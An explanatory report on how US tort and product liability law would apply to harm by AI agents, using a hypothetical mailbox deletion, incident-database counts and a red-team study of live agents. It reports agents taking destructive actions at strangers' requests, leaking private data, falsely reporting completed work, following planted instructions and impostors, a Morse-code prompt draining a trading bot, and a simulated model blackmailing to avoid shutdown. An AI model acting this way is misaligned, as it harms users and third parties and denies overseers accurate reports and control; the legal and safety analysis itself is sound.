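# Documented harm by deployed AI systems and what it means for liability law

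## What must an injured person prove to win a claim over an AI system?

Liability law determines who pays when an AI system causes harm, and in the United States most of it is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that states, rather than the federal government, set most of the rules and that judges developed many of them case by case. A few recent statutes deal with chatbots, but courts mostly apply to AI the rules they already apply to harm caused by cars or careless accountants. It is still partly uncertain how well those rules fit AI. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law (the "Restatements") many courts follow, announced a project on AI liability in 2024. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two professors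 leading it, said in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there was not yet enough case law to restate.

Suppose a design studio subscribes to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans and acts over several steps using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The studio's office manager tells the agent to tidy the shared mailbox. The agent permanently deletes 400 old messages, including the only finished scans of a book, sent by a client. The client, a small publisher, spends $8,000 on rescanning and loses a $40,000 order because of the delay. A printer the publisher had booked loses a week's work.

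The publisher could consider suing the developer, the deployer or the user. The developer is the company that built the agent or its underlying model. The deployer is the studio, which put the system to work for its own purposes, and the user is the office manager. The publisher is a third party because it did not make, deploy or use the agent. It has a contract with the studio but not with the developer, which will matter when it tries to recover money.

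Nobody can sue the agent. The law distinguishes subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not, and AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). When a dog bites someone, its owner pays. A corporation can be a defendant because the law makes it a legal person, but no legal system has done the same for an AI system. American courts do hear cases with names like *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but there the court is asserting authority over property whose owner is absent or unknown, and the property itself has no liability. English law appears to take the same approach, judging by a UK legal taskforce's draft statement, which is summarized in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The agent also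 owns nothing, so a judgment against it would not pay for new scans. The publisher has to trace its loss to a person or a company.

### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and Geistfeld's colleague on the American Law Institute project, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The claimant must prove every element of negligence, normally by showing that each is more likely than not.

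The publisher must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. For injury to people or property, the duty is very broad. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with the defendant. The developer therefore owes the publisher this duty even though it has never heard of the publisher. Contracts can sometimes limit the duty, but a disclaimer in the studio's subscription terms would not normally bind a publisher that never agreed to them.

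Breach means that the defendant did less than a reasonably careful person would have done in its position. The publisher might argue that the developer tested too little how the agent handles attachments, or did not require confirmation before permanent deletion. It might also argue that the studio gave the agent unrestricted deletion rights and kept no backups, and that the office manager gave a sloppy instruction. Common practice in the trade is relevant but not decisive. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds the same rule in a 1905 treatise on elevators and uses the treatise to argue that old law copes well with new machines.

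Nobody can fully explain why the agent deleted the scans. Alexander and colleagues think that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to say what reasonable care required. Ramakrishnan is less worried, pointing out that courts judge human error without understanding how the brain works, and that in car cases they look at the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident rates. He seems to be right about breach, which depends on what people did before the accident.

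Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone in the defendant's position has been careless. In the classic case, from England in 1863, a barrel fell from a flour dealer's window onto a passer-by. Dickinson describes the doctrine as shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, while Ramakrishnan says it only permits the jury to infer negligence, which helps the claimant less. He wants courts to create a similar rule for AI models that plainly malfunction, so that the claimant could reach a jury without expert testimony. The rule would be harder to apply to the deleted mailbox than to a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, because a vague instruction from the office manager might explain the deletion just as well as a fault in the agent.

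The publisher must next prove causation in fact. Under the usual "but for" test, it must show that it would still have its scans if the defendant had acted with reasonable care. This means connecting the loss to the careless part of the defendant's conduct, not just showing that the agent deleted the scans. How hard that is depends on which failing the publisher alleges. If it alleges too little testing, it must show that more testing would have exposed the problem and led the developer to change the product. If it alleges a missing confirmation step, it has fewer steps to prove, but the developer will argue that the office manager would have clicked "yes" anyway.

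Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that opaque models make this link so hard to prove that developers should be liable without proof of fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often ease the burden when the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. In failure-to-warn cases, for example, many courts presume that people would have heeded a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that a jury may find causation if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. But courts have discretion over whether to ease the burden, and they tend to do so once the evidence of breach is strong, so a publisher with a weak case on breach cannot count on it.

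Proximate cause limits liability to foreseeable harm. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, the harm must be of the same general type that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and the claimant must be among the people foreseeably at risk. The publisher should have little trouble showing this, because losing other people's files is about the most obvious risk of letting software delete mail.

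### Which losses count

The last element of negligence is damage of a kind the law recognizes, and the publisher may well lose its case on this element. Tort law readily compensates bodily injury and damage to property, but much less readily compensates purely financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury to the claimant's own person or property.

Two cases show how strict the rule is. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller. The company that had chartered the boat lost the use of it but recovered nothing, because its loss arose only through its contract with the owner. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that relied on a negligently prepared audit report could not recover from the accountants. According to Ramakrishnan, a defendant has no duty to protect a claimant from such losses unless there is a contract,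 invited reliance or some other special relationship between them.

The printer in the example is in the charterer's position and almost certainly gets nothing in tort. The publisher's tort claim depends on whether the deleted scans were its property. If they were, the $8,000 is the cost of repairing property damage, and the lost order may be recoverable as a consequence of that damage. If they were not, the whole $48,000 is purely financial loss, and the publisher has to rely on its contract with the studio. The law is unsettled on whether digital files count as property. Dickinson notes that New York's highest court extended the tort of conversion to digital property in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), and that courts have divided on the question. Conversion protects people against others taking or controlling their property, and it normally requires a deliberate act, so the ruling helps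 the publisher only by analogy. When agents work on files and accounts, whether the harm counts as property damage could decide more claims than any dispute about fault.

The law also gives narrow protection against emotional harm without physical injury. A New Jersey court held in 2011 that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who suffered distress after it served them meat. Ramakrishnan thinks such limits leave a "remedial black hole" around AI. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, standard negligence doctrine gives the customer no claim against the developer, although a human fraudster would be liable. He wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover AI behaviour that would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The American Law Institute's project is for now limited to bodily injury and property damage, according to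 The ALI Adviser.

A claimant who proves all of this receives compensatory damages, which are meant to restore what was lost and can include a sum for pain and suffering. Courts add punitive damages only for especially bad conduct.

### Product liability

Under product liability law, manufacturers and sellers are liable for harm caused by a defective product. The law protects third parties as well as buyers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), so the publisher could bring a product liability claim against the developer. It could not bring one against the studio, which does not sell the agent. The law covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so it would not apply if a developer used the agent only inside its own business.

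An AI agent may not count as a product under product liability law. Many courts used to limit product liability to tangible things such as cars and drugs, reasoning that software was a service or that the harm came from ideas and expression. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that some courts have more recently accepted that mass-marketed software can be a product when the harm stems from design features the developer controls. One federal trial court has applied that reasoning to a chatbot. The agent in the publisher's case should be easier to treat as a product, because the complaint concerns what it did rather than anything it wrote.

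The publisher must then show one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked bottle in a sound batch. A corrupted software update might qualify. A tendency to delete too much, which every copy of the agent shares, does not fit the category well. It is hard to say what design the tendency departs from, because developers find a model's internal settings through automated trial and error rather than specifying each one. This is a problem for claimants, because manufacturing defects are the only category in which liability has stayed truly strict. Dickinson observes that the law on the other two has gradually moved back towards negligence.

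A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan. Under the consumer-expectation test, one of the two main tests courts use, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Few people expect a tidying tool to destroy attachments permanently. But the test suits users better than third parties. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by people hurt when someone turned fertilizer into a bomb, partly because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. The publisher could face a similar defense if the studio knew that the agent deleted mail permanently. Under European law, the standard is instead the safety that "a person is entitled to expect".

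The other test weighs the risks of the design against its benefits, and usually requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the developer could have built at acceptable cost. The mailbox case looks strong on this test because the agent could have moved messages to a recoverable folder for 30 days, which would have taken some extra storage. California's rule is even more favorable to claimants. Under its standard jury instruction, once they prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Ramakrishnan objects that the test distracts juries when the real failing was poor testing or monitoring, which are not part of the design. This objection is strong when a model has a hidden bad tendency, but much weaker when the system lacks an undo function.

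A product has a warning defect if it lacks adequate instructions or warnings. The publisher would argue that the developer should have told customers that deletion was permanent. Because that warning would have gone to the studio and not the publisher, the publisher would also have to persuade the court that the studio would have acted differently if warned.

### Strict and vicarious liability

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. Outside product cases, it applies only in a few situations, including some harm by animals and "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. If it applied here, the publisher would not have to prove breach, but it would still have to prove causation and a kind of loss the law compensates. Several scholars want to extend strict liability to AI, but a court would have to stretch the "abnormally dangerous" category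 considerably to include tidying a mailbox.

Vicarious liability holds one person liable for a wrong that another commits while acting for them. The standard case is an employer's liability for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job. If the office manager carelessly told the agent to delete everything older than a year, the studio is liable for that carelessness even if its own policies were faultless. This is probably the publisher's simplest way to hold the studio liable.

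Some scholars propose holding the studio or the developer vicariously liable for the agent, as if it were an employee. The deletion would at least fall within the agent's assigned task. The employee analogy is weaker in Ramakrishnan's example of an agent that is sent to buy party supplies but strikes up an unrelated conversation and defrauds a stranger. But vicarious liability requires an underlying tort, and an object cannot commit one. A court would have to decide what it means for software to be "negligent". Mihailis Diamantis suggests comparing the harm an AI system causes with the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task, and Dickinson lists this among the workable options. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can pick the right comparison group for general-purpose systems. A human clerk seems a fair comparison for a system that sorts mail, but it is harder to name one for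 an agent that runs a whole household.

### Compensation and deterrence

Liability has two main aims, apart from punishing bad conduct. Compensation repairs the victim's loss, and deterrence gives people who create risks a reason to reduce them. An award of damages does both, but other arrangements can achieve one without the other. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort liability with no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without asking who was to blame. A fund of that kind could give the publisher its $8,000 within weeks, but it would give the developer little reason to build the 30-day folder unless the developer's contributions rose with its record of accidents. A fine payable to the state would give the developer that reason but would not compensate the publisher. Liability serves neither aim well when the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning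 unable to pay what a court might award.

People who care mainly about compensation may not want a lawsuit at all. Dickinson argues that private insurance is more efficient than no-fault liability at handling losses that nobody wrongfully caused. Liability deters harm only if whoever pays could have prevented it, and even then it can encourage the wrong behavior. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that tests thoroughly for dangers creates evidence for future claimants, so the prospect of liability can discourage testing. The need to prove causation has a similar effect. Victims of a cyberattack can more easily trace it to a model that runs on its developer's servers, where use leaves logs, than to one that anybody can download, so a developer may escape more claims by choosing the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court may find the choice itself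 careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability has no similar check. The mailbox agent raises the same problem on a small scale. If its developer keeps no record of what the agent deleted, or on whose instruction, the publisher has much less evidence to show a jury.

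## What do the incident databases record, and what can a count show?

The publisher whose scans the agent deleted would have a stronger case if the same thing had already happened to other people, because the developer could then hardly call the loss unexpected. The publisher's lawyers would probably start by searching the public databases of AI incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, while a near miss is one that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. The best-known databases treat this distinction differently, and their totals differ by a factor of more than ten.

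### How the databases collect and classify events

A US nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database. Its stated scope is "harms or near harms realized in the real world". Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the database asks people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway. Human editors then decide what to accept, merge reports of the same event and give each event a number. The site names only two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. That is more than half of the numbers issued, which have reached at least 1697 according to the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*.

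The database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton's earlier roundups listed 109 for February to April 2026, 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and 101 for August to October 2025 (Atherton 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), which brings the twelve-month total to 466. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth 2026), an article for TIME, reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video (fabricated footage, typically of real people) have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

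The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, uses language models for most of the equivalent work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same story into "events". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model uses three of the articles to write the title and summary and identify the type of harm. It also compares the event with the ten most similar existing entries to decide whether the event is new. The OECD does not independently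 verify the news reports.

Under the OECD's definitions, an incident involves actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The hazard category is much wider than near misses, because nothing needs to have gone wrong. In early December 2026, the OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, held about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The newest hazards included a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit.

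The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. The firm Arcola AI runs the database's reports through a language-model pipeline, which tags each incident by cause, timing, severity and type of harm. The pipeline tagged about half of all incidents as intentional, only 2% as occurring before deployment, and 26% as "high risk" under the European Union's AI Act. According to the tracker's website, the pipeline's tags match expert consensus about as well as two experts' tags match each other, although Booth wrote in January 2026 that the researchers had not yet fully validated it. Better tagging would not correct a bias in which incidents the database's editors accept, so the tracker cannot independently confirm a trend in the database.

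### Misuse by people and failures of the system

The MIT finding on intent matters because liability works differently when a person sets out to do harm. Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and uses it to extort money from her father. The software did what the fraudster wanted, and the fraudster is the obvious defendant. To recover from the developer, the father would have to show that it should have guarded against this misuse, and he could face the same difficulty as the claimants in the fertilizer bomb case. When an agent deletes a database that nobody asked it to touch, there may be no deliberate wrongdoer, and the claim then rests on negligence or product liability. The "intentional" tag is only a rough guide to whether an entry involves deliberate harm, since a language model applied it to news reports and no court has made a finding.

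Most of the recent growth is in misuse. In the batch from May to July 2026, Atherton groups 27 incidents under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under synthetic sexual imagery. These make up 43% of the batch, and in most of them somebody used AI against somebody else. Another 18 concern vehicles, robots and other systems in the physical world. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by the titles, about half of those involve people exploiting AI systems, such as an X user who reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot hand over $200,000 in tokens. Others are much closer to the mailbox case. One agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta executive's emails even though she told it to stop.

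These headings also change between roundups. For February to April, Atherton listed seven failures of agents and workflow software under one heading and five cases of malicious use under another. The later count of eleven is more than 50% higher than the seven failures alone, but slightly lower than the total of twelve when the malicious cases are included.

For misuse cases, the databases often lack a record of whose product was involved. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton told him that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, reporters name Meta but seldom find out which tool produced the fake. A ranking of companies by incident count therefore partly measures how visible they are, and a victim may have nobody to sue except the platform.

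### Misbehavior that users report

News editors have little reason to cover an agent that wrecks one person's files, so the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for such cases on the social network X. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how credibly it showed an AI system acting against its user's intentions or concealing what it did. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents.

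The scoring did fairly well in a test on 52 posts. Two human experts reached an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the model reached 0.77 against their consensus. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark, which the researchers give to cases with partial evidence, minor behavior or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. Screenshots can be faked, and the researchers concede that poor understanding of instructions may explain the worst data losses better than any hidden goal. That distinction matters less to a claimant, who has lost the files either way, than to a safety researcher.

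The think tank has kept counting through its Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) gives more than 300 reported incidents for July 2026, almost double the June figure. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件* (2026), from the Chinese news site Sina, gives 306 for July, 158 for June and 1,664 in total, although it is unclear when that total starts.

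Counts of agent misbehavior thus differ widely. The AI Incident Database added seven agent and workflow failures from February to April 2026. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, lists 44. Shaffer Shane and his coauthors found 319 in the last month of their study. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by their models. These figures cover different periods, and many of the companies' episodes may have harmed nobody. Still, the spread suggests that a count depends mainly on where the counters look and how much evidence they require.

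### Gaps, delays and double counting

All three databases depend heavily on the press. Journalists cover some harms and not others, and volunteers submit only part of the coverage. Shaffer Shane and his coauthors found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their cases, which they attribute partly to the technical nature of the failures and the lack of a human story. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is careful to present its findings as changes in media coverage. Some failures never become public, and legal duties to report cover only the most serious events. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems in July 2026, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

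The AI Incident Database also records many events late. Going by the dates in the list for May to July 2026, only 56 of the 148 incidents happened in those three months, and more than 50 happened before 2026, the earliest in 2020. Atherton warns readers about this, and about the clusters that his own research creates. Reports of manipulated election videos led him to search Kosovo's local press, working backwards. As a result, about 15 of the 148 entries, including more than half of those on political influence, concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The search preserved cases that foreign media had ignored, but it also accounts for over a third of the increase from the previous batch.

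The OECD's automated system works quickly, but it attaches new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. Two entries dated 1 December 2026 describe what is apparently the same attack on Canadian government networks. One of them also covers a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the United Kingdom, and the system labels the combined entry an incident. Grouping cases into one entry can also make a count too low. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the think tank's study of nearly 700 cases as a single item. Long-term trends are even less reliable, because the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries.

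### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky AI systems are, because nobody knows how much people use them. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and cause 100 incidents, or 10 per million tasks. The next year they carry out 30 million tasks and cause 200 incidents, or about 6.7 per million, a third lower. The developer could truthfully say that its agents had become safer, even though incidents had doubled and twice as many people needed compensation.

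In practice there is a further unknown, since the databases contain only the failures that somebody reports:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures recorded

A rise in the total can come from any of the three factors. Shaffer Shane and his coauthors found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the five months they studied, from 65 to 319. Posts reporting this sort of behavior, credible or not, rose only 1.7-fold, so more posting about AI probably does not explain the whole increase. Dividing by 1.7 as a crude allowance for the extra posting leaves a 2.9-fold increase. But if people gave agents about three times as much work in March as in October, failures per task did not rise. That is quite possible, because several new coding models and OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, came out in the meantime. The researchers say they cannot separate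 these explanations.

Only partial figures exist on how much AI is used. Matias and Zhang write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that an agent system Meta launched in September quickly passed four million users. Neither number measures how many tasks the agents performed or how many of those could have caused serious loss. The OECD divides its incidents by all AI-related news events, and the developers of its monitor found that this share stayed stable while the volume rose. According to the monitor's website, the share has now fallen. But the number of AI stories is a poor measure of AI use, because a wave of articles about stock prices would lower the OECD's percentage even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

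### What the publisher could prove with a database

The publisher could use the databases to show that this kind of failure was publicly known. The AI Incident Database has entries for an agent that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while organizing a desktop, and for another that reportedly wiped a user's drive while trying to clear a cache. One well-documented case that closely resembles the publisher's would help more than a total of 19,533, because most of that total has nothing to do with deletion. Whether knowing about such a case obliges a company to prevent the next one is a separate legal question.

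The attempted deletion of the Meta executive's emails happened in February 2026, but the editors did not give it an incident number until May at the earliest. If the developer released its agent in April, it could have read the original posts and news stories but not the database entry. The lawyers should therefore rely on the date when the posts and stories became public.

The databases would not help a court much in deciding who was at fault. Most titles in the AI Incident Database contain words such as "reportedly" or "allegedly", and its index of companies lists "alleged" developers and deployers. An entry rarely establishes whether the user gave a careless instruction, the deployer granted too much access or the developer skipped a test.

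The publisher also could not use a count to show how likely the deletion was. Likelihood matters in negligence because people reasonably take more precautions against common accidents than against rare ones. The best evidence is probably in the developer's logs, which may show how many deletion tasks its agents performed and how often users complained or restored their files. In an American lawsuit, the publisher could demand those records before trial. The developer might want to produce them if they showed only one bad deletion in ten million.

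## What happened when researchers tested live AI agents?

Outsiders rarely see a developer's logs, but they can run agents themselves, keep every message and try to make something go wrong. Security specialists call this a red-team study. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing six AI agents that had working email accounts and their own computers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what the agents did.

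### Six agents and twenty testers

The researchers built the agents with OpenClaw, which connects a language model to messaging apps, files and other tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from anyone's real one), 20 gigabytes of storage, a ProtonMail email account and unrestricted use of the command line.

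Each agent also had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The other testers had no authority over it but could write to it by email or on Discord, a chat service, much as customers, suppliers and strangers can write to an office. Some made ordinary requests, while others impersonated owners or applied emotional pressure.

The paper presents eleven main cases and five failed attacks. In one of the eleven, an agent successfully taught another to download research papers, so Shapira and colleagues' project website lists ten vulnerabilities and six "safety behaviors".

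The agents resisted some attacks. An agent called Ash rejected more than fourteen attempts to give it disguised instructions, and it refused to forge the sender of an email. Another, Jarvis, would not alter stored messages, although it was technically able to. Both Claude agents, Doug and Mira, turned away a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. But they checked his claim poorly, by asking the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. In the last case, Doug warned Mira about a suspicious request, but Mira had already carried it out.

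### The email program that Ash deleted

Natalie Shapira gave Ash an invented password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed on a public channel that a secret existed. She asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting single messages because its email setup was incomplete. It suggested weaker remedies, then a complete reset of the email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Shapira approved the reset, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its email setup without the knowledge of its owner, Chris Wendler, and reported that the reset was complete.

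Published accounts disagree about what Ash destroyed. The revised paper mostly calls it a local email client, but also describes Wendler reinstalling a "mail server". The project website still refers to an entire mail server, and Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* describes the agent resetting "the entire email server". "Client" is much more accurate. Ash deleted software and settings on its own virtual machine, but the messages stayed with ProtonMail, where Wendler found the supposedly deleted email. "Server" probably refers to a program on the virtual machine that passed mail between the agent and ProtonMail.

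Wendler therefore lost the agent's access to email and the time he spent restoring it, but apparently no messages. That is closer to a near miss than to the destruction of a company's mail, and the difference would largely determine the size of a claim. A lawyer who told a jury that the agent had destroyed a mail server would lose credibility once the defendant showed that the mailbox was intact.

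The episode also shows a weakness in a safeguard that the publisher in the mailbox example might propose, which is to have the agent ask for confirmation before taking a drastic step. This protects the owner only if the agent asks the owner, and Ash asked the person who wanted the deletion.

### Private data, loops and false reports

Ash also gave a researcher with no authority over it a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for more, it supplied the full text of nine unrelated messages. Jarvis managed the mailbox of a fictional graphic designer, where the researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed everything without redaction. Doug declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but volunteered the owner's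 private email address.

The designer did not exist, so nobody suffered a loss from that disclosure. A real designer would have had an obvious grievance. But negligence law limits claims for financial loss and distress, so they might have struggled to recover much before somebody misused the bank details.

The researchers tried four times to draw agents into endless loops, with mixed results. In the first attempt, Ash watched its files for changes, saw nothing more happening and stopped after about three minutes. In the second, it started two background programs that had no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the tester asked what ten such tasks would do, it correctly predicted that they would waste resources, but it left both programs running. In the third, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source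 code publicly. It recognized the mistake after about six minutes.

In the fourth attempt, a tester told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other. Shapira and her coauthors first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days, but later corrected this to about one hour, after which the agents ended it themselves. The background programs are therefore the better example of an endless process. In either case, the owner pays for the computing time even though a stranger started the process.

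In several of these cases, agents falsely reported that they had completed work. Ash said it had deleted the secret while the email was still in the mailbox. After publishing a researcher's name without asking, it told him that its record of him was gone, although that record was still in the current conversation. It also said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but continued to respond. Mira promised to refuse certain requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting note of that promise in its memory files.

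An agent's false report could do more damage than the original mistake. The studio in the mailbox example might recover the scans from a backup if it learned of the deletion the same day, but if the agent reported that it had archived everything safely, nobody would look until the backup had expired. An agent's summary is also weak evidence of what it did, so a court would need the underlying system records.

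In one of the remaining failures, about ten emails with large attachments overloaded a mail system. In another, Moonshot's service cut off an agent's answers on politically sensitive subjects. An impostor got Ash to wipe its memory files and hand over administrative control. Another tester planted rules in a shared document, which led Ash to remove people from the Discord server. Ash also emailed its contacts a false accusation against an invented person. If the person had been real, the email could have led to a claim for defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement.

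### Why the agents failed and who might be to blame

According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents lacked a "stakeholder model", meaning a reliable picture of whom they served, who else their actions affected and what they owed to each. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner, but the language model receives both the instructions and all incoming messages as text and cannot verify who wrote what. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

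The agents also had little sense of their own limits. The researchers use coauthor Reuth Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined subtasks. At level 3, it can also recognize when it can't handle a situation and hand control to a person. The agents in the study had a level 2 understanding of their work but took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and rewriting their own instructions. They also lost track of who could read which channel. Ash once said it would reply only by email, but posted the reply on a public Discord channel.

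*AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions* (Boran, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, summed up in its title. This explanation fits the background programs well but the email case less well, because Ash did what Shapira had twice approved, and the problem was that Shapira had no right to approve it.

Some of the flaws are much easier to fix than others. Adding a tool for deleting single emails is ordinary engineering. The researchers also suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord number into the agent's instructions, which would have made the impersonation harder with almost no extra work. But they regard the mixing of instructions with other text as a structural feature of language models that no patch will remove. A product liability claimant who must show a reasonable alternative design could therefore do so easily for the missing tool. For the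 structural flaw, the claimant would probably have to argue that the agent should never have had the power to do so much damage.

The researchers list five possible culprits for the email case:

- Shapira, who asked for the deletion
- Ash, which carried it out
- Wendler, who had not set up access controls
- the developers of OpenClaw, who gave the agent unrestricted use of the command line
- the company that trained a model susceptible to this kind of pressure

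The researchers do not choose among the five candidates, which would take a legal theory of who answers for an act that no person intended. Two of the five are weaker candidates than the list suggests. Ash cannot be a defendant, and OpenClaw's developers can point out that the research team, by its own description, loosened the default settings to allow unrestricted command-line access. Wendler would be an awkward claimant because he was both the deployer and the main victim. A stranger whose private emails leaked would not have that problem.

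### What the study can establish

Shapira and her coauthors set out to show that serious failures were possible, which requires only one example. They did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and they did not document every unsuccessful attack. Ash was involved in seven of the ten failures, so much of the evidence concerns one agent on one model. The two Claude agents were involved in fewer failures, but the testers did not give every agent the same challenges, so the lower count does not show that Claude was safer.

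The conditions were also unusually permissive. OpenClaw's security guidance is written for a single trusted operator and states that the software does not protect adversarial users from one another. The researchers acknowledge that they went against such recommendations by letting many people talk to each agent. A developer facing a lawsuit would certainly point this out, but the defense has limits. An agent that handles its owner's mail will read messages from strangers even if only one person gives it orders, and the attack with large attachments came by email.

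People started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw lets agents wake themselves at intervals or schedule tasks, but these agents rarely used those features and kept asking for instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. The study is therefore better evidence about agents under pressure from people than about agents working alone for days.

It is reasonable to expect other products to fail in similar ways. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examines OpenClaw's code as of February 2026, calls the framework "highly representative" of current agents because companies often copy or adapt such open-source projects. Failure rates may still differ greatly between products.

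Like the database entries, the study could help the publisher prove that the harm was foreseeable. By the end of February 2026, it was public knowledge that an agent without a suitable deletion tool might resort to a drastic one. The study would not help prove that the studio's agent had the same flaw, or that the risk was large when the orders came from an office manager who meant no harm.

### Simulations and measured failure rates

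Simulations give researchers more control than live tests but are less realistic. In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them a reason to act against their employer. In one scenario, an agent learned from company email that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Nobody in the scenario asked for blackmail, whereas a tester pushed Ash towards most of its mistakes. But the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the 96% rate applies only to that scenario and is not the chance that an office agent will blackmail someone.

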